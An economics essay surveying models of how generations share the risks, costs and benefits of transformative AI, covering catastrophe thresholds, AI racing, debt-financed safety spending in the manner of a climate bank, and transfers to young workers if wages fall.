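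Giving the old some power can help if people discount heavily. With β = 0.4, a discount rate of about 3 percent a year, the young alone would set the threshold between 17 and 25 percent, while the planner would set it at 13 percent. Equal power gives 9 to 11 percent, which is too cautious. If the young have 65 percent of the power, the planner's threshold is one possible outcome. Pitsuwan therefore recommends a political system that favours the young, though not completely.

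This advice covers only temporary catastrophes. For an irreversible one, the same voting rule, with β back at 0.9, gives the opposite result. Even with equal power, people would go to between 6 and 8 percent, above the planner's 5 percent. The outcome would match the planner's if the young had between 30 and 41 percent of the power, leaving the majority to the old.

### Why the old are cautious in this model

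In timing models such as Bostrom's, however, self-interest leads older people to want an early launch, so the result above doesn't show that older voters will protect the world from reckless AI development. The models give different results because they assume different benefits.

The gains Pitsuwan considers are careers and company profits, which go to the generation that develops the technology. The old can lose from it but cannot gain, so they oppose it. Pitsuwan notes that debt and carbon emissions usually work the other way round, since the old benefit first and leave the harm to the young. In the timing models, by contrast, the main benefit is life-extending medicine, which the old need soonest.

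A modest medical benefit is enough to change an old person's mind. Suppose p is 30 percent, so that using the technology carries a 15 percent risk of death, and an 80-year-old expects to live another ten years without it. If success would add two years, going ahead gives an average of 0.85 × 12, or 10.2 years, which is slightly better than ten. A cure for ageing would make the selfish case for going ahead much stronger. Pensions invested in AI companies would give old people another reason to favour it.

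Pitsuwan offers another reading of the model, in which each generation lives for only one period and the losses in "old age" represent its concern about a catastrophe harming its children. That reading avoids the problem, but we can't use it to predict how real pensioners would vote. Whether giving old people more say would slow AI down probably depends on whether they expect AI to bring them cures or only to make other people rich.

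### Learning without taking the risk

Perhaps the least realistic assumption for AI is that people learn only by using the technology. Researchers can also test a system before its release or study a weaker one. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where people scale up a technology and see what happens, from learning by waiting, where understanding improves with time.

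The planner's answer can change greatly if people can learn by waiting. Suppose research would show within one period whether the technology is dangerous, whatever people did in the meantime. Early use would then only teach people what they would soon learn anyway, so the planner should allow it only if the immediate benefit of 0.1 is larger than the expected harm. That requires a p below 10 percent instead of 38 percent for a temporary catastrophe, and below 1 percent instead of 5 percent for an irreversible one. The finding that selfish generations are too cautious therefore depends heavily on there being no safer way to learn.

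Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, and that it is the only such policy the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. That would be valuable for a policy that has to last, but the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. A later generation with different interests might still abolish the limit.

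People may also learn less from using AI safely than from using Pitsuwan's technology safely, because AI systems keep getting stronger. An appendix to the paper considers two generations and a danger that changes. Suppose p is 30 percent, s is 0.1 and there is no discounting. If the technology is dangerous, full use causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3 in the first generation and 0.4 in the second. The first generation gains a net 0.01 from its own full use. But if that use turned out to be safe, p would fall to 23 percent, low enough for the second generation to use the more dangerous version, which would expose the first to an expected loss of 0.084. The first generation therefore does best by using the technology at 74 percent of full intensity. Safe use at that level lowers p only to 25 percent, the point at which the second generation no longer gains from using it. People might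 likewise limit their use of safe AI systems so that their successors do not become overconfident about stronger ones, though they would have to be very far-sighted. Laboratory games give better evidence of whether anyone behaves this way.

### Extinction, racing and speed

In the irreversible version of the model, every later generation is born and suffers the damage. Extinction would mean that those people never exist, so the planner's limit of 5 percent applies to extinction only if never existing counts as a loss equal to that damage. On a narrow person-affecting view, the losses are 1.9 for each young person (1 now and 0.9 for the old age they will not have) and 1 for each old person. The technology is then worth using up to a belief of 0.1/(0.5 × 2.9), or about 7 percent. Selfish generations use it up to a belief of between 9 and 14 percent, so they take too much risk even if losses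 to the unborn are excluded, because the young still ignore the old.

The model also has one decision-maker at a time, whereas several companies and countries are developing AI at once. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are many companies, they race even if reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win. Pitsuwan's generations rush to go first for much the same reason.

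Competition could also make the whole process very short. In an illustrative scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger that its speed adds. If all three followed the common pace that suited them best, the process would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) gives more reason for hope about very dangerous races, because in its two-firm model permanent racing is possible only when the risk of disaster is low.

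Even 69 months is far shorter than one period in Pitsuwan's model, which lasts about thirty years. On that timescale, the same companies and governments would make every decision before a new generation came to power. A child who was ten when the process began would still be too young to vote when it ended. Agreements among the people now in charge would therefore matter more than promises between generations.

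## Passing part of the bill to later generations

Even if people alive today make every important decision about transformative AI, they may not have to pay the whole cost of making it safe. Later generations would benefit from that safety and will probably be richer, so it seems reasonable to charge them for part of it. But nobody in 2060 can send resources back to 2030. Economists who studied how people provide for old age worked out how far people can get around this limit.

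### Samuelson's consumption loan

*An exact consumption-loan model of interest* (Samuelson, 1958) provides the basic model. In a simplified version, people work for one period and are retired for the next. Each worker produces 100 units of food, which spoil before the next period, and retirees produce nothing. Workers would give up some food now to have some in old age, but they can't store it or lend it to retirees, who will die before the loan is due. Everyone therefore eats 100 units when young and nothing when old.

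In Samuelson's own version, people work for two periods and retire in a third, so older workers can lend to younger ones. This does little to fund retirement, because younger workers have little reason to borrow. With a constant population, logarithmic utility and no discounting, the market interest rate is about −70 percent per period, so older workers lend 43 units and get back 13. Each person eats 143 units when young, 43 in middle age and 13 in retirement, though everyone would be much better off with 67 in each period.

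If every worker in the two-period model gives 40 units to the retired and the population is constant, each person consumes 60 units when young and 40 when old. This is far better than consuming 100 when young and nothing when old. The first retirees receive 40 units without having contributed. That gift leaves no generation worse off, as long as another generation always follows.

The return on this arrangement equals population growth. A worker who contributes 40 later receives 40 × (1 + n), where n is population growth per period. If each generation is 50 percent larger than the last, there are three workers for every two retirees, so each worker later receives 60. That is a return of 50 percent per period, or about 1.4 percent a year if a period lasts thirty years. If each generation is 20 percent smaller than the last, each worker receives only 32. If workers contribute a fixed share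 of their wages, wage growth also raises the return.

Workers in this scheme feed the retired and later collect from people who were not yet born at the time, so something has to carry their claim forward. A state pension does this by law, and money does it by custom, because workers will sell food for tokens if they expect the next generation to accept them. With a fixed number of tokens and a workforce that grows by 50% each period, a token buys 50% more by the time its owner retires. A government can also sell bonds to workers, use the proceeds to repay retired bondholders, and repeat this forever. In these models, it never has to eliminate the debt, as the economist Karl Shell notes in *Overlapping Generations*.

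But all of this works only if no generation is known to be the last. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will be born after period 10. Workers in period 10 gain nothing by feeding the old, since nobody will feed them in period 11, so they refuse. Workers in period 9 foresee this and refuse too, and so on back to the first period. Tokens and bonds become worthless for the same reason. A government could force people to pay anyway, but then each member of the last generation would lose 40 units.

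### If all generations could trade at once

Shell showed in 1971 that the market outcome would still be poor if the unborn could trade with the living. Until then, many economists had blamed the outcome on the absence of the unborn. In *An Interview with Karl Shell* (Spear and Wright 2001), he gives the example of George Washington and Buck Rogers, a comic-strip hero who wakes up in the twenty-fifth century. Letting the two men trade would change nothing, because neither has anything the other wants.

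A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose workers produce 80 units of food and retirees grow 20 in their gardens, with a constant population, logarithmic utility and no discounting. Someone who eats 80 units when young and 20 when old values a little extra food in old age four times as much as the same amount in youth. Suppose also that everyone who will ever live can meet before time begins and trade food to be delivered in any period. If food in each period costs four times as much as food in the period before, nobody wants to trade. Yet everyone would be better off if each worker gave 30 units to a retiree. Every worker would eat 50 units in youth and 50 in old age, and the first retirees would get 50 instead of 20.

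Economists usually prove that competitive markets are efficient by adding up everyone's wealth and showing that any arrangement people liked better would cost more than the total. Here the total is 100 × (1 + 4 + 16 + …), which is infinite, so the proof fails. Shell attributes this to a "double infinity" of people and dated goods. Hellwig (2023), in *The Economics of Hilbert's Hotel*, compares the model to a hotel with infinitely many rooms, all full, where the manager can still fit in a new guest by moving everyone to the next room. Samuelson's first retirees are like that guest, since each generation passes the cost to the next and no generation is last.

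So letting the unborn bargain would not by itself produce the gain Samuelson described. Climate change and unsafe AI are different because in both, earlier people harm later ones. The earlier people could sell the later ones a promise to do less harm, but the later ones would still need a way to pay for it.

### What debt does to capital

Real people can save by owning machines, buildings and land. Peter Diamond added capital to the model in 1965 and studied the effects of government debt. Workers who buy government bonds have less left to invest in capital. With fewer machines, later workers produce less and earn lower wages, while interest rates rise.

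Whether this is a loss depends on how the return on capital compares with the economy's growth rate. If growth is higher, people have invested so much in capital that everyone could gain by holding less of it and relying more on Samuelson's scheme. If the return on capital is higher, later people pay for whatever the first retirees receive.

Suppose capital returns 4 percent a year and the economy grows at 2 percent. Workers put £100 billion into a new pension scheme, which passes it straight to retirees. Thirty years later, contributions have grown with the economy, so these workers receive £181 billion. If they had bought capital, they would have had £324 billion. Discounted at 4 percent to the scheme's start, their loss is £44 billion, the next generation's is £25 billion, the following generation's is £14 billion, and so on. Leaving aside changes in wages and interest rates, the losses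 add up to the £100 billion that the first retirees received.

Today's workers bear nearly half of the cost in this example. A government could spare them by selling them bonds that pay the full 4 percent. After thirty years it would owe £324 billion. It could cover £181 billion of that with new borrowing without the debt growing faster than the economy, but it would have to raise the other £143 billion in taxes.

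Government borrowing can cost more than it appears to. The US government's real thirty-year borrowing cost is 2.0 percent, roughly the rate at which the American economy has been growing, so a moderate debt would seem to need hardly any extra taxes. But if bonds displace private investment that would have earned the 7 percent assumed in US guidance, later generations lose much more than the interest payments.

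An AI boom also would not automatically make old debts easy to repay. Interest rates tend to rise with growth, and under the Ramsey rule with μ = 1 and any pure time preference, they stay above the growth of consumption per head. Only debt that a government took on at a fixed rate, before lenders expected the boom, would shrink relative to GDP, and the lenders would bear the loss. A debt of 3 percent of GDP, borrowed for thirty years at 2 percent, would end up at 0.3 percent of GDP if the economy grew at 10 percent a year.

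### Paying the living to cut emissions

In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), the philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley apply these ideas to climate policy. They argue that the world can control climate change without anyone in any generation making a sacrifice.

They imagine two islands. The wind carries smog from Windward Island to Leeward Island, and blows so hard that the Leeward Islanders can send nothing back, including payment for cutting the smog. But the Windward Islanders also regularly float gifts downwind. If they cut their smog and keep some of the gifts as payment, both islands can end up better off.

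People alive today leave later generations roads, cities and natural resources as well as greenhouse gases, so they can cut emissions and compensate themselves by leaving less of the rest. Foley made this argument in 2009 and developed it with Armon Rezai and Lance Taylor. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year, consumes 75 and invests 25 in ordinary capital. If it moves 3 of those 25 units into cutting emissions, people now still consume 75. At a return of 4 percent a year, the 3 units would have grown to about 10 after thirty years. Later generations lose those 10 units, but they are better off overall if the climate damage they avoid is worth more than that.

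This method would fail if living people were completely selfish and left things behind only by accident, because they would already keep everything they could use. Broome and Foley think this assumption is implausible, but they also describe a method that works for selfish people. Suppose generation A harms generation C, the two never overlap, and generation B overlaps with both. Cutting emissions costs A 10 units and saves C 30. B pays A 15 units while A is old, and C later pays B 20, which makes up for the wait. A gains 5, C gains 10, and B is no worse off. Higher pensions would have this effect.

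Broome and Foley point out that nobody literally borrows from the future, though it is convenient to describe the plan as government debt that later generations redeem, as the economics blog Mainly Macro (2012) does. Suppose a government borrows £100 from Anna in 2030 and repays her heir, Clara, by taxing Ben in 2060. The repayment moves money from Ben to Clara, so it doesn't make the people of 2060 poorer as a group. The effect on them depends on what Anna would otherwise have done with her money. If she would have bought a machine, the people of 2060 have one machine fewer. If she would have spent it on a holiday, she paid for the policy herself by consuming less in 2030.

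Debt therefore spares the present generation only if it reduces other investment or leads to a transfer between age groups, for instance if Anna is still alive in 2060 and young workers pay the tax. It may do neither if parents save more to help their children pay the future taxes, as Robert Barro argued in 1974 that they might. The present generation would then bear the cost. A single country can also avoid cutting its own investment for a while by borrowing abroad, but the world as a whole cannot.

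In Broome and Foley's plan, a World Climate Bank would sell bonds to pay for clean energy and to compensate people who lose from higher energy prices. Selling the bonds would raise interest rates, which would discourage the least profitable ordinary investments. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, they have in mind bonds that last about 300 years, whereas bond markets usually treat fifty years as long-term. Carbon taxes or a share of national tax revenues would cover the interest.

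### How much every generation could gain

In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021) used a detailed simulation to test whether such a policy could benefit everyone. Their model has 55 overlapping generations, three fossil fuels that become more expensive to extract, and clean energy. They looked for the carbon tax and transfers that would raise the welfare of every generation, living and unborn, by the same percentage, and make that percentage as large as possible.

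If damage from climate change is at the high end of estimates, the best carbon tax starts at $70 per ton of carbon dioxide and rises by 1.5 percent a year. It makes every generation almost 5 percent better off, but only with large transfers between them. *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy* (Karp, Peri and Rezai, 2021) summarizes a more modest case, in which the tax starts at $30 and everyone gains the equivalent of 0.73 percent of consumption. Future generations pay 8 percent of their lifetime consumption, and current ones receive 1.2 percent of theirs. These figures imply that without transfers, the tax would cost living people about half a percent of their consumption and benefit later people by nearly 9 percent, which would give the living a selfish reason to vote against it.

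The results are less encouraging once the model divides the world into regions. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, by Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, finds that an equal gain for everyone would require exceptionally high payments from future generations in some regions. If every generation's payments stay below 10 percent of its consumption, everyone can still gain at least 4 percent. But the carbon tax does far too little to limit climate change unless all the major emitters, above all China, adopt it immediately.

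Loans can also change which policy looks best. Fries and Quante (2023), in *Accounting for Financing Risks improves Intergenerational Equity of Climate Change Mitigation*, used William Nordhaus's climate model, DICE. In the standard version, later generations bear higher climate costs relative to GDP than earlier ones. Fries and Quante let governments use loans to spread the cost of cutting emissions over time, and gave extra weight to very large damages. With these changes, emissions in the model fell sooner and the burden was more equal across generations. They also propose keeping total climate costs below 3 percent of GDP in every period.

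All these simulations assume that governments carry out the plan for many decades. They show that there are enough resources to make every generation better off, but they don't show that any government would collect 8 percent of people's consumption to fulfil an agreement made generations earlier.

### When today's owners share in later benefits

Markets may sometimes let living people collect part of the later benefit without debt or pensions. Suppose a share pays £10 a year for ever and investors want a return of 5 percent. If each year there is a 1 percent chance that an AI accident wipes out the company, the share is worth about £167. If a safety programme removes the danger, the price rises to £200. An eighty-year-old owner can then sell at once for £33 more, even though the added safety will mostly benefit others after her death.

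*The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (Karp and Rezai, 2012) models this effect with a tax that protects a natural resource. The old own all the capital and sell it to the young. A healthier environment will make capital more productive later, so the price of capital rises now and the old gain. The young pay exactly what the capital is worth to them, so they don't share this gain, and the tax lowers their wages. If the resource is shrinking, they lose overall. The main conflict is therefore between the young and old people alive when the tax begins, rather than between the living and the unborn. The government can resolve this conflict by giving the first young generation a larger share of the tax revenue than later ones will receive. Everyone then gains, even though people in the model don't care about their descendants.

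For simplicity, Karp and Rezai assume that nobody can build new capital and that existing capital never wears out. They report that the old still gain in a model with new investment, even if capital wears out at 6 percent a year. The result depends more on how much people mind uneven consumption over their lives, and Karp and Rezai assume they don't mind it at all (μ = 0). Karp, Peri and Rezai let μ vary. Climate policy tends to raise asset prices by making capital more productive in future, and to lower them by reducing present incomes, which leaves people less to save. The first effect is stronger when μ = 0, so a modest policy raises asset prices, but the second is stronger when μ = 2, a conventional value, and asset prices fall. In that case, self-interested voters initially adopt a significant climate policy only if the young have a lot of influence, and the policy stays well below what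 a social planner would choose.

How long assets last still matters, because owners gain only if they have something left to sell. If capital depreciates by 2 to 6 percent a year, 11 to 49 percent of today's stock will be left after 35 years. Land lasts indefinitely, but the chips in AI data centres become obsolete within several years. Landowners therefore have a financial interest in how safe the world is in 2060, while chip owners have very little. A safety policy might even hurt shareholders in AI companies if it delays their profits.

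### Default, injustice and lost investment

Generation B in the pension example pays first and has to trust that C will pay later. If C refuses, B has made the sacrifice for everyone. Lenders face the same risk. A borrower with a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 years without a default, and a 74 percent chance of getting through 30. Lenders who charged an extra percentage point of interest to cover the risk would raise the final repayment on a 30-year loan by about a third.

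Broome and Foley worry that countries might withdraw from their proposed bank, so they suggest making membership of the bank a condition for belonging to the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Generations might also enforce payment themselves. Antonio Rangel showed in 2003 that selfish generations can keep up transfers if each one withholds support from a generation that failed to pay its share. But refusing to pay is also an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to refuse, so his result shows only that cooperation is possible.

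A moral objection to these schemes is that they pay people to stop doing harm. Broome and Foley accept this. If someone hurts you every day and you pay them to stop, you may both be better off, but the injustice remains. They don't think the living have a right to compensation, and they agree with Stern and Nordhaus that the best policy would require some sacrifice now. They propose paying only because decades of climate negotiations suggest that governments will not accept that sacrifice. They think most of the gains should go to the poor and to people who have emitted little.

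The objection applies to AI companies too. If governments paid them to delay dangerous systems, some might build or threaten to build such systems to get paid. But Broome and Foley would compensate the owners of oil companies only for what their reserves are really worth, which is less than the market price, because burning all the known reserves would wreck the economy that is supposed to buy the oil. By the same reasoning, a government need not compensate AI investors for profits they could have made only by releasing systems too dangerous to use.

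Debt may also displace useful investments such as housing and power lines, because higher interest rates discourage the projects with the lowest private returns. AI data centres would probably be among the last investments displaced, since investors expect high returns from them. If the safety programme failed, later generations would have less capital without being any safer.

The non-identity problem also makes it unclear what "everyone gains" means over such long periods. Broome (2018) acknowledges in *Efficiency and Future Generations* that common notions of efficiency fail in this case, and proposes a new one. The simulations avoid the problem by comparing typical people born in the same year under different policies, which is sensible enough for planning taxes.

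### Borrowing for AI safety

*Is there anything like green bonds for x-risk mitigation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the idea of extending Broome and Foley's plan to projects that longtermists care about, and sets credit risk aside. Extinction would leave nobody to repay or collect a loan, so the conditions below concern only disasters that people would survive, such as an AI accident that ruins the economy.

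Suppose the United States borrows $56 billion a year for ten years, the amount Jones's rough calculation supports once corrected. The total is $560 billion, about 1.8 percent of one year's GDP. Repaying it after thirty years at a real interest rate of 2 percent would take about $1 trillion. But if the bonds displaced private investment that would have earned 7 percent, later Americans would be about $4.3 trillion poorer. The programme has to be worth more than $4.3 trillion to them.

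If US GDP grows 2 percent a year, it will be about $56 trillion in thirty years. The programme would then break even if it lowered the chance of a disaster costing a full year's GDP by nearly eight percentage points, or the chance of one costing ten years' GDP by about 0.8 points. That standard is hard to meet for a disaster people would survive. It is easier to meet if the displaced investments would have earned less than 7 percent, and Broome and Foley's argument about the least profitable projects is a reason to think they would have.

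The benefits would also have to last long enough to reach the people charged for them. Research that prevents a permanent loss of control over AI helps people in 2060, so it is fair to charge them for some of it, but they have much less reason to pay for protecting today's consumers from chatbot fraud. And the money would have to produce safety that would not otherwise exist. If qualified researchers are scarce, a sudden $56 billion a year might mostly raise their salaries, and later taxpayers would be paying for those raises.

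A government can pass on the cost of research and testing much more easily than the harm a long delay does to people, since money cannot make up for a treatment that comes too late. Other countries would also have to cooperate, because later Americans would get little for their money if a rival launched an unsafe system anyway.

AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect. If the dangerous period lasts years rather than centuries, a government can use ordinary thirty-year bonds, and lenders need not trust an institution to survive for 300 years. Many of today's children would help repay the bonds through their taxes, at around the age of forty. Their ability to pay would depend on how AI had affected their incomes by then. If wages had collapsed, a tax on wages could not service the debt, and the government would have to tax the owners of capital instead.

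## Compensating the young when AI succeeds but wages fall

AI could work as intended and make the economy larger, yet still leave most young people worse off. They live mainly on wages, while older people have most of the machines, shares and professional skills that AI may make more valuable. Unlike a lost life, a lost wage can be replaced with money, so a government could in principle compensate young people in full.

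### How better machines can make later generations poorer

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes an economy in which people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half of their wages. They put the savings into machines and their own training, and in old age they live on what both earn. One unit of machinery does the work of u young workers. Output is

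Q = 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4, where N = L + uM.

L is the number of young workers, fixed at 1, M is the quantity of machines and S is the skill of the old. (The text of the paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results fit 0.6 and 0.4.)

An unexpected improvement raises u from 1 to 10, and unskilled work becomes abundant. The wage drops from 5.1 to 2.5, while the income of the old, who own all the machines and skills, jumps from 13 to 49. The young now save half as much as their parents did, so the next generation starts work in an economy with fewer machines and skills. Output rises from 18 to 52 when the machines improve, then falls to 28 and settles at 23. Savers also shift from training to machines, which now earn more, and this lowers the wage further, to 2.0, where it stays.

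The table measures lifetime welfare as the steady level of consumption that would give the same welfare. Its last column shows the effect of a public fund.

| Generation | Wage when young | Income when old | Lifetime welfare | Welfare with a public fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead before the machines improve | 5.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Old when they improve | 5.1 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Young when they improve | 2.5 | 25.7 | 5.7 | 19.3 |
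| Born later | 2.0 | 20.6 | 4.6 | about 16 |

Without the fund, people born later lose a fifth of their welfare. "Misery" is a strong word for their lives, though, because they consume more in total than people did before the improvement (21.6 units instead of 15.6). But nearly all of that consumption comes in old age, and they consume 60 percent less when young.

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the government creates the fund by taking 22 percent of the machines from the old when the improvement arrives. These machines earn about 6.3 units. They last only one period, so the government spends 0.25 units replacing them and pays most of the earnings to the young. It does the same in every later period. The old are still far better off than if the machines had never improved. Under the same equations, a levy of 2.4 percent would be enough to restore later generations' original welfare and would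 cost the old only 1.4 percent of their income.

The remedy is this cheap because a machine in the model returns twenty times its cost each period (10.6 percent a year if a period lasts thirty years), and this return doesn't fall as the fund grows. A real fund would have to be larger. Paying the young also keeps the cost down by raising investment, because they save half of what they receive while the old save nothing.

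The levy works best as a surprise, because savers who expected it would buy fewer machines or move them abroad. A later government might also spend the fund instead of renewing it. In this example, the young people who benefited would gain less than 4 percent in income, and the next generation's income in youth would fall by about 70 percent.

### When later workers lose and when they gain

Wages fall in this model only if machines replace unskilled workers easily enough. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of machines to workers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If skilled labour earns 40 percent of income, as in the example, better machines lower the wage only if the elasticity is above 2.5, and the example assumes it is infinite.

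Falling wages do not necessarily make later generations worse off, because better machines also raise the return on savings. A tenfold improvement in machines multiplies the long-run wage by 0.4 and the return by 4. People who save half of their wages are worse off overall, but the equations imply that they would be better off if they cared enough about old age to save more than two-thirds.

*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, also finds that the outcome depends on how much people save. In the model, as the economist Alex Imas explains in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, programmers write code, and an improvement makes the code last longer. At first this raises demand for programmers, so wages and saving rise. Later, firms rely on the accumulated code and hire fewer programmers, who move into personal services and push down pay there too. When people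 save little, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Wages end up 25 percent lower, the capital stock 65 percent lower and long-run welfare 16.5 percent lower. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement raises welfare permanently.

In some versions of the model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), small improvements in robots hurt later generations, while large ones help them in the long run.

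Imas doubts that AI will shrink the economy. Each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds time to respond. That is little comfort to someone who starts work as wages fall, since 35 years is most of a career. In a model by the economists Berg, Buffie and Zanna, published by the International Monetary Fund, automation lowers real wages at first and eventually raises them, though this can take generations.

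Other models are more optimistic. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI separately from other capital and lets it replace workers in some tasks while making them more productive overall. In this model, better AI raises wages and welfare, and wages fall only if AI replaces labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from technologies that could do only some of people's work, so they are a weak guide to AI that could do nearly all of it.

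Under the Ramsey rule, the present generation can fairly keep more or borrow if wages keep growing. But in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, later people are a fifth worse off and an extra pound is worth about a quarter more to them, so the present generation should leave them more. Since nobody knows which case AI will bring, a transfer that depends on what happens to young people's wages seems better than one fixed in advance.

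### Losing the chance to learn

Some evidence suggests that AI is already affecting young workers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025, revised in 2026) cites several studies that find junior workers' employment has done relatively worse in occupations more exposed to AI, including two from 2025 by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Hosseini and Lichtinger. These studies compare groups, so they don't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed. They also don't track where the affected workers went next.

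Ide looks at where young people work because they learn by working beside experts. In his model, each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. The best experts hire several novices each, which spreads the best methods and drives growth. If machines take over some of the junior work, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire find jobs with weaker experts, learn less and later have less to teach. Output rises at first, but growth can then slow even if total entry-level employment stays the same.

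A novice might be willing to pay to learn from a top surgeon or lawyer, but has no savings and can't easily borrow, because a lender can't repossess skills after a default. At most, the novice can offer to work for free, and automation makes that work less valuable. Paying these people cash at fifty would not give them, or those they might have taught, the expertise they missed. Subsidizing training posts with the best employers would address the problem directly, although officials might struggle to identify those employers. The subsidy may also be unnecessary, because experts may take on more novices than before if AI saves them enough time to run more projects.

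### Insuring with AI shares

Workers who fear that AI will reduce their wages could buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if it does. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from an outline by the economist Andrew Chen, estimates what this insurance might cost. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. If the chance of such an advance is 1 percent a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times, so £1,000 buys £38 a year in dividends from AI companies or £75 from others. Investors in AI companies accept the lower income in return for the protection.

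This protection is only partial, because ordinary households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in unlisted companies. It is also hardest to get for the people who need it most. A 60-year-old with savings can buy AI shares but has few years of wages left to insure, while a 20-year-old has a whole career to insure but usually little money. People not yet born can't buy anything. Chen's model leaves out these differences because it has one representative household.

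A rush to own AI could hurt the young further. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI takes over all human work and that households receive the income from it in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives. Households then try to out-save each other, but none gets ahead because they all save more. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Higher rates would be hardest on people who need to borrow for a home or education. If a government could credibly promise in advance to share AI's income equally, households would have no reason to compete for it.

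Transfers after an AI advance could help households far more than owning shares. Chen considers a huge advance that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share of it to a twentieth of its former size, leaving the household with half its old consumption. If the government taxed AI owners' consumption at 30 percent and wasted 27 percent of the revenue, the household would still consume 3.5 times as much as before the advance. The government could waste 87 percent of the revenue without leaving the household worse off than before the advance. In the smaller advance, it could waste at most 40 percent. Compensation is therefore easiest to afford when AI produces explosive growth, and harder when AI replaces many workers without making the economy much larger.

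Chen's paper also suggests that people without insurance might block AI even if they would probably gain from it. In its example, a household has a 70 percent chance of more than doubling its consumption and a 30 percent chance of losing a quarter of it. Chen says the general result is wrong as written, but holds if extinction risk is left out. Even then, the household must be extremely cautious to refuse the gamble. It refuses if the curvature of utility, μ, is 10, but would accept at 4, the value in the paper's main example.

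### Who pays and who receives at each age

Governments could raise the money from wages, capital, AI services or consumption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these options based on who would earn the economy's income. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work remains scarce and workers earn a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, their share falls towards zero. Software's share also shrinks, because it can be copied onto any suitable machine, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital.

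The survey compares rich and poor rather than old and young. Adding age gives roughly this picture:

| Policy | Who mainly pays | Who mainly receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on workers whose pay AI raises | Experienced workers | Junior workers whose pay AI lowers | AI later replaces experienced workers too |
| Tax on capital or computing power, shared out equally | Owners, who tend to be older | Everyone, with the young receiving it for longest | Owners move their capital abroad |
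| Tax on AI services, shared out equally | AI companies and their customers | Everyone, with the young receiving it for longest | Revenue shrinks as AI becomes abundant |
| Consumption tax, shared out equally | All spenders, including retired people living on savings | Everyone, with the young receiving it for longest | It misses income that AI companies reinvest |
| Public fund with equal stakes | Owners when the fund starts | Living people and later generations | A later government spends it |
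| Capital grant at birth | Taxpayers at the time | Children, once they grow up | It misses people already in their teens and twenties |
| State pension funded from wages | Workers | Retired people | Total wages fall |

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) analyses the tax in the first row. Total output rises with better AI, so workers whose pay goes up can compensate those whose pay goes down and still be better off. The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax, but a high tax could lead some experienced workers to retire early, taking their knowledge with them.

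State pensions are the most exposed to falling wages. Suppose wages are 60 percent of GDP and pensions cost 10 percent of GDP, which takes a wage tax of about 17 percent. If AI doubles GDP but cuts the wage share to 20 percent, total wages fall by a third, and the same pensions require a tax of 25 percent. If pensions keep pace with GDP, the tax rises to 50 percent. Contributors would also fall further behind people who invest in capital. In the *Smart Machines* economy, a worker who contributed 0.2 units would get back 0.2 in old age, while the same amount invested in machines would return 4.1.

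Old people should not have to compensate the young simply because they are old. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares in the United States, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything. Many retired people own almost no shares and depend on pensions funded by wages, so they could lose alongside the young. Funding the compensation through a tax on ownership, rather than a cut in all pensions, would spare them.

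Taxing ownership is difficult because capital can move abroad. Growiec and colleagues think international cooperation would often be necessary. They also discuss selling permits to build robots and AI computers, which would be harder to evade because companies would pay before building. Land can't move, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of national income, so even taking half of those earnings would raise less than 2.5 percent of national income. A country that imports its AI would also find the owners harder to tax because they live elsewhere. One proposal would base companies' contributions on their sales in each country.

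The survey ranks a tax on AI services, such as a charge per unit of text a model processes, as the least effective option in the long run. This ranking assumes that the price of AI software roughly follows what the software adds to output. If a few companies kept a monopoly and charged high prices, the tax could raise money for much longer.

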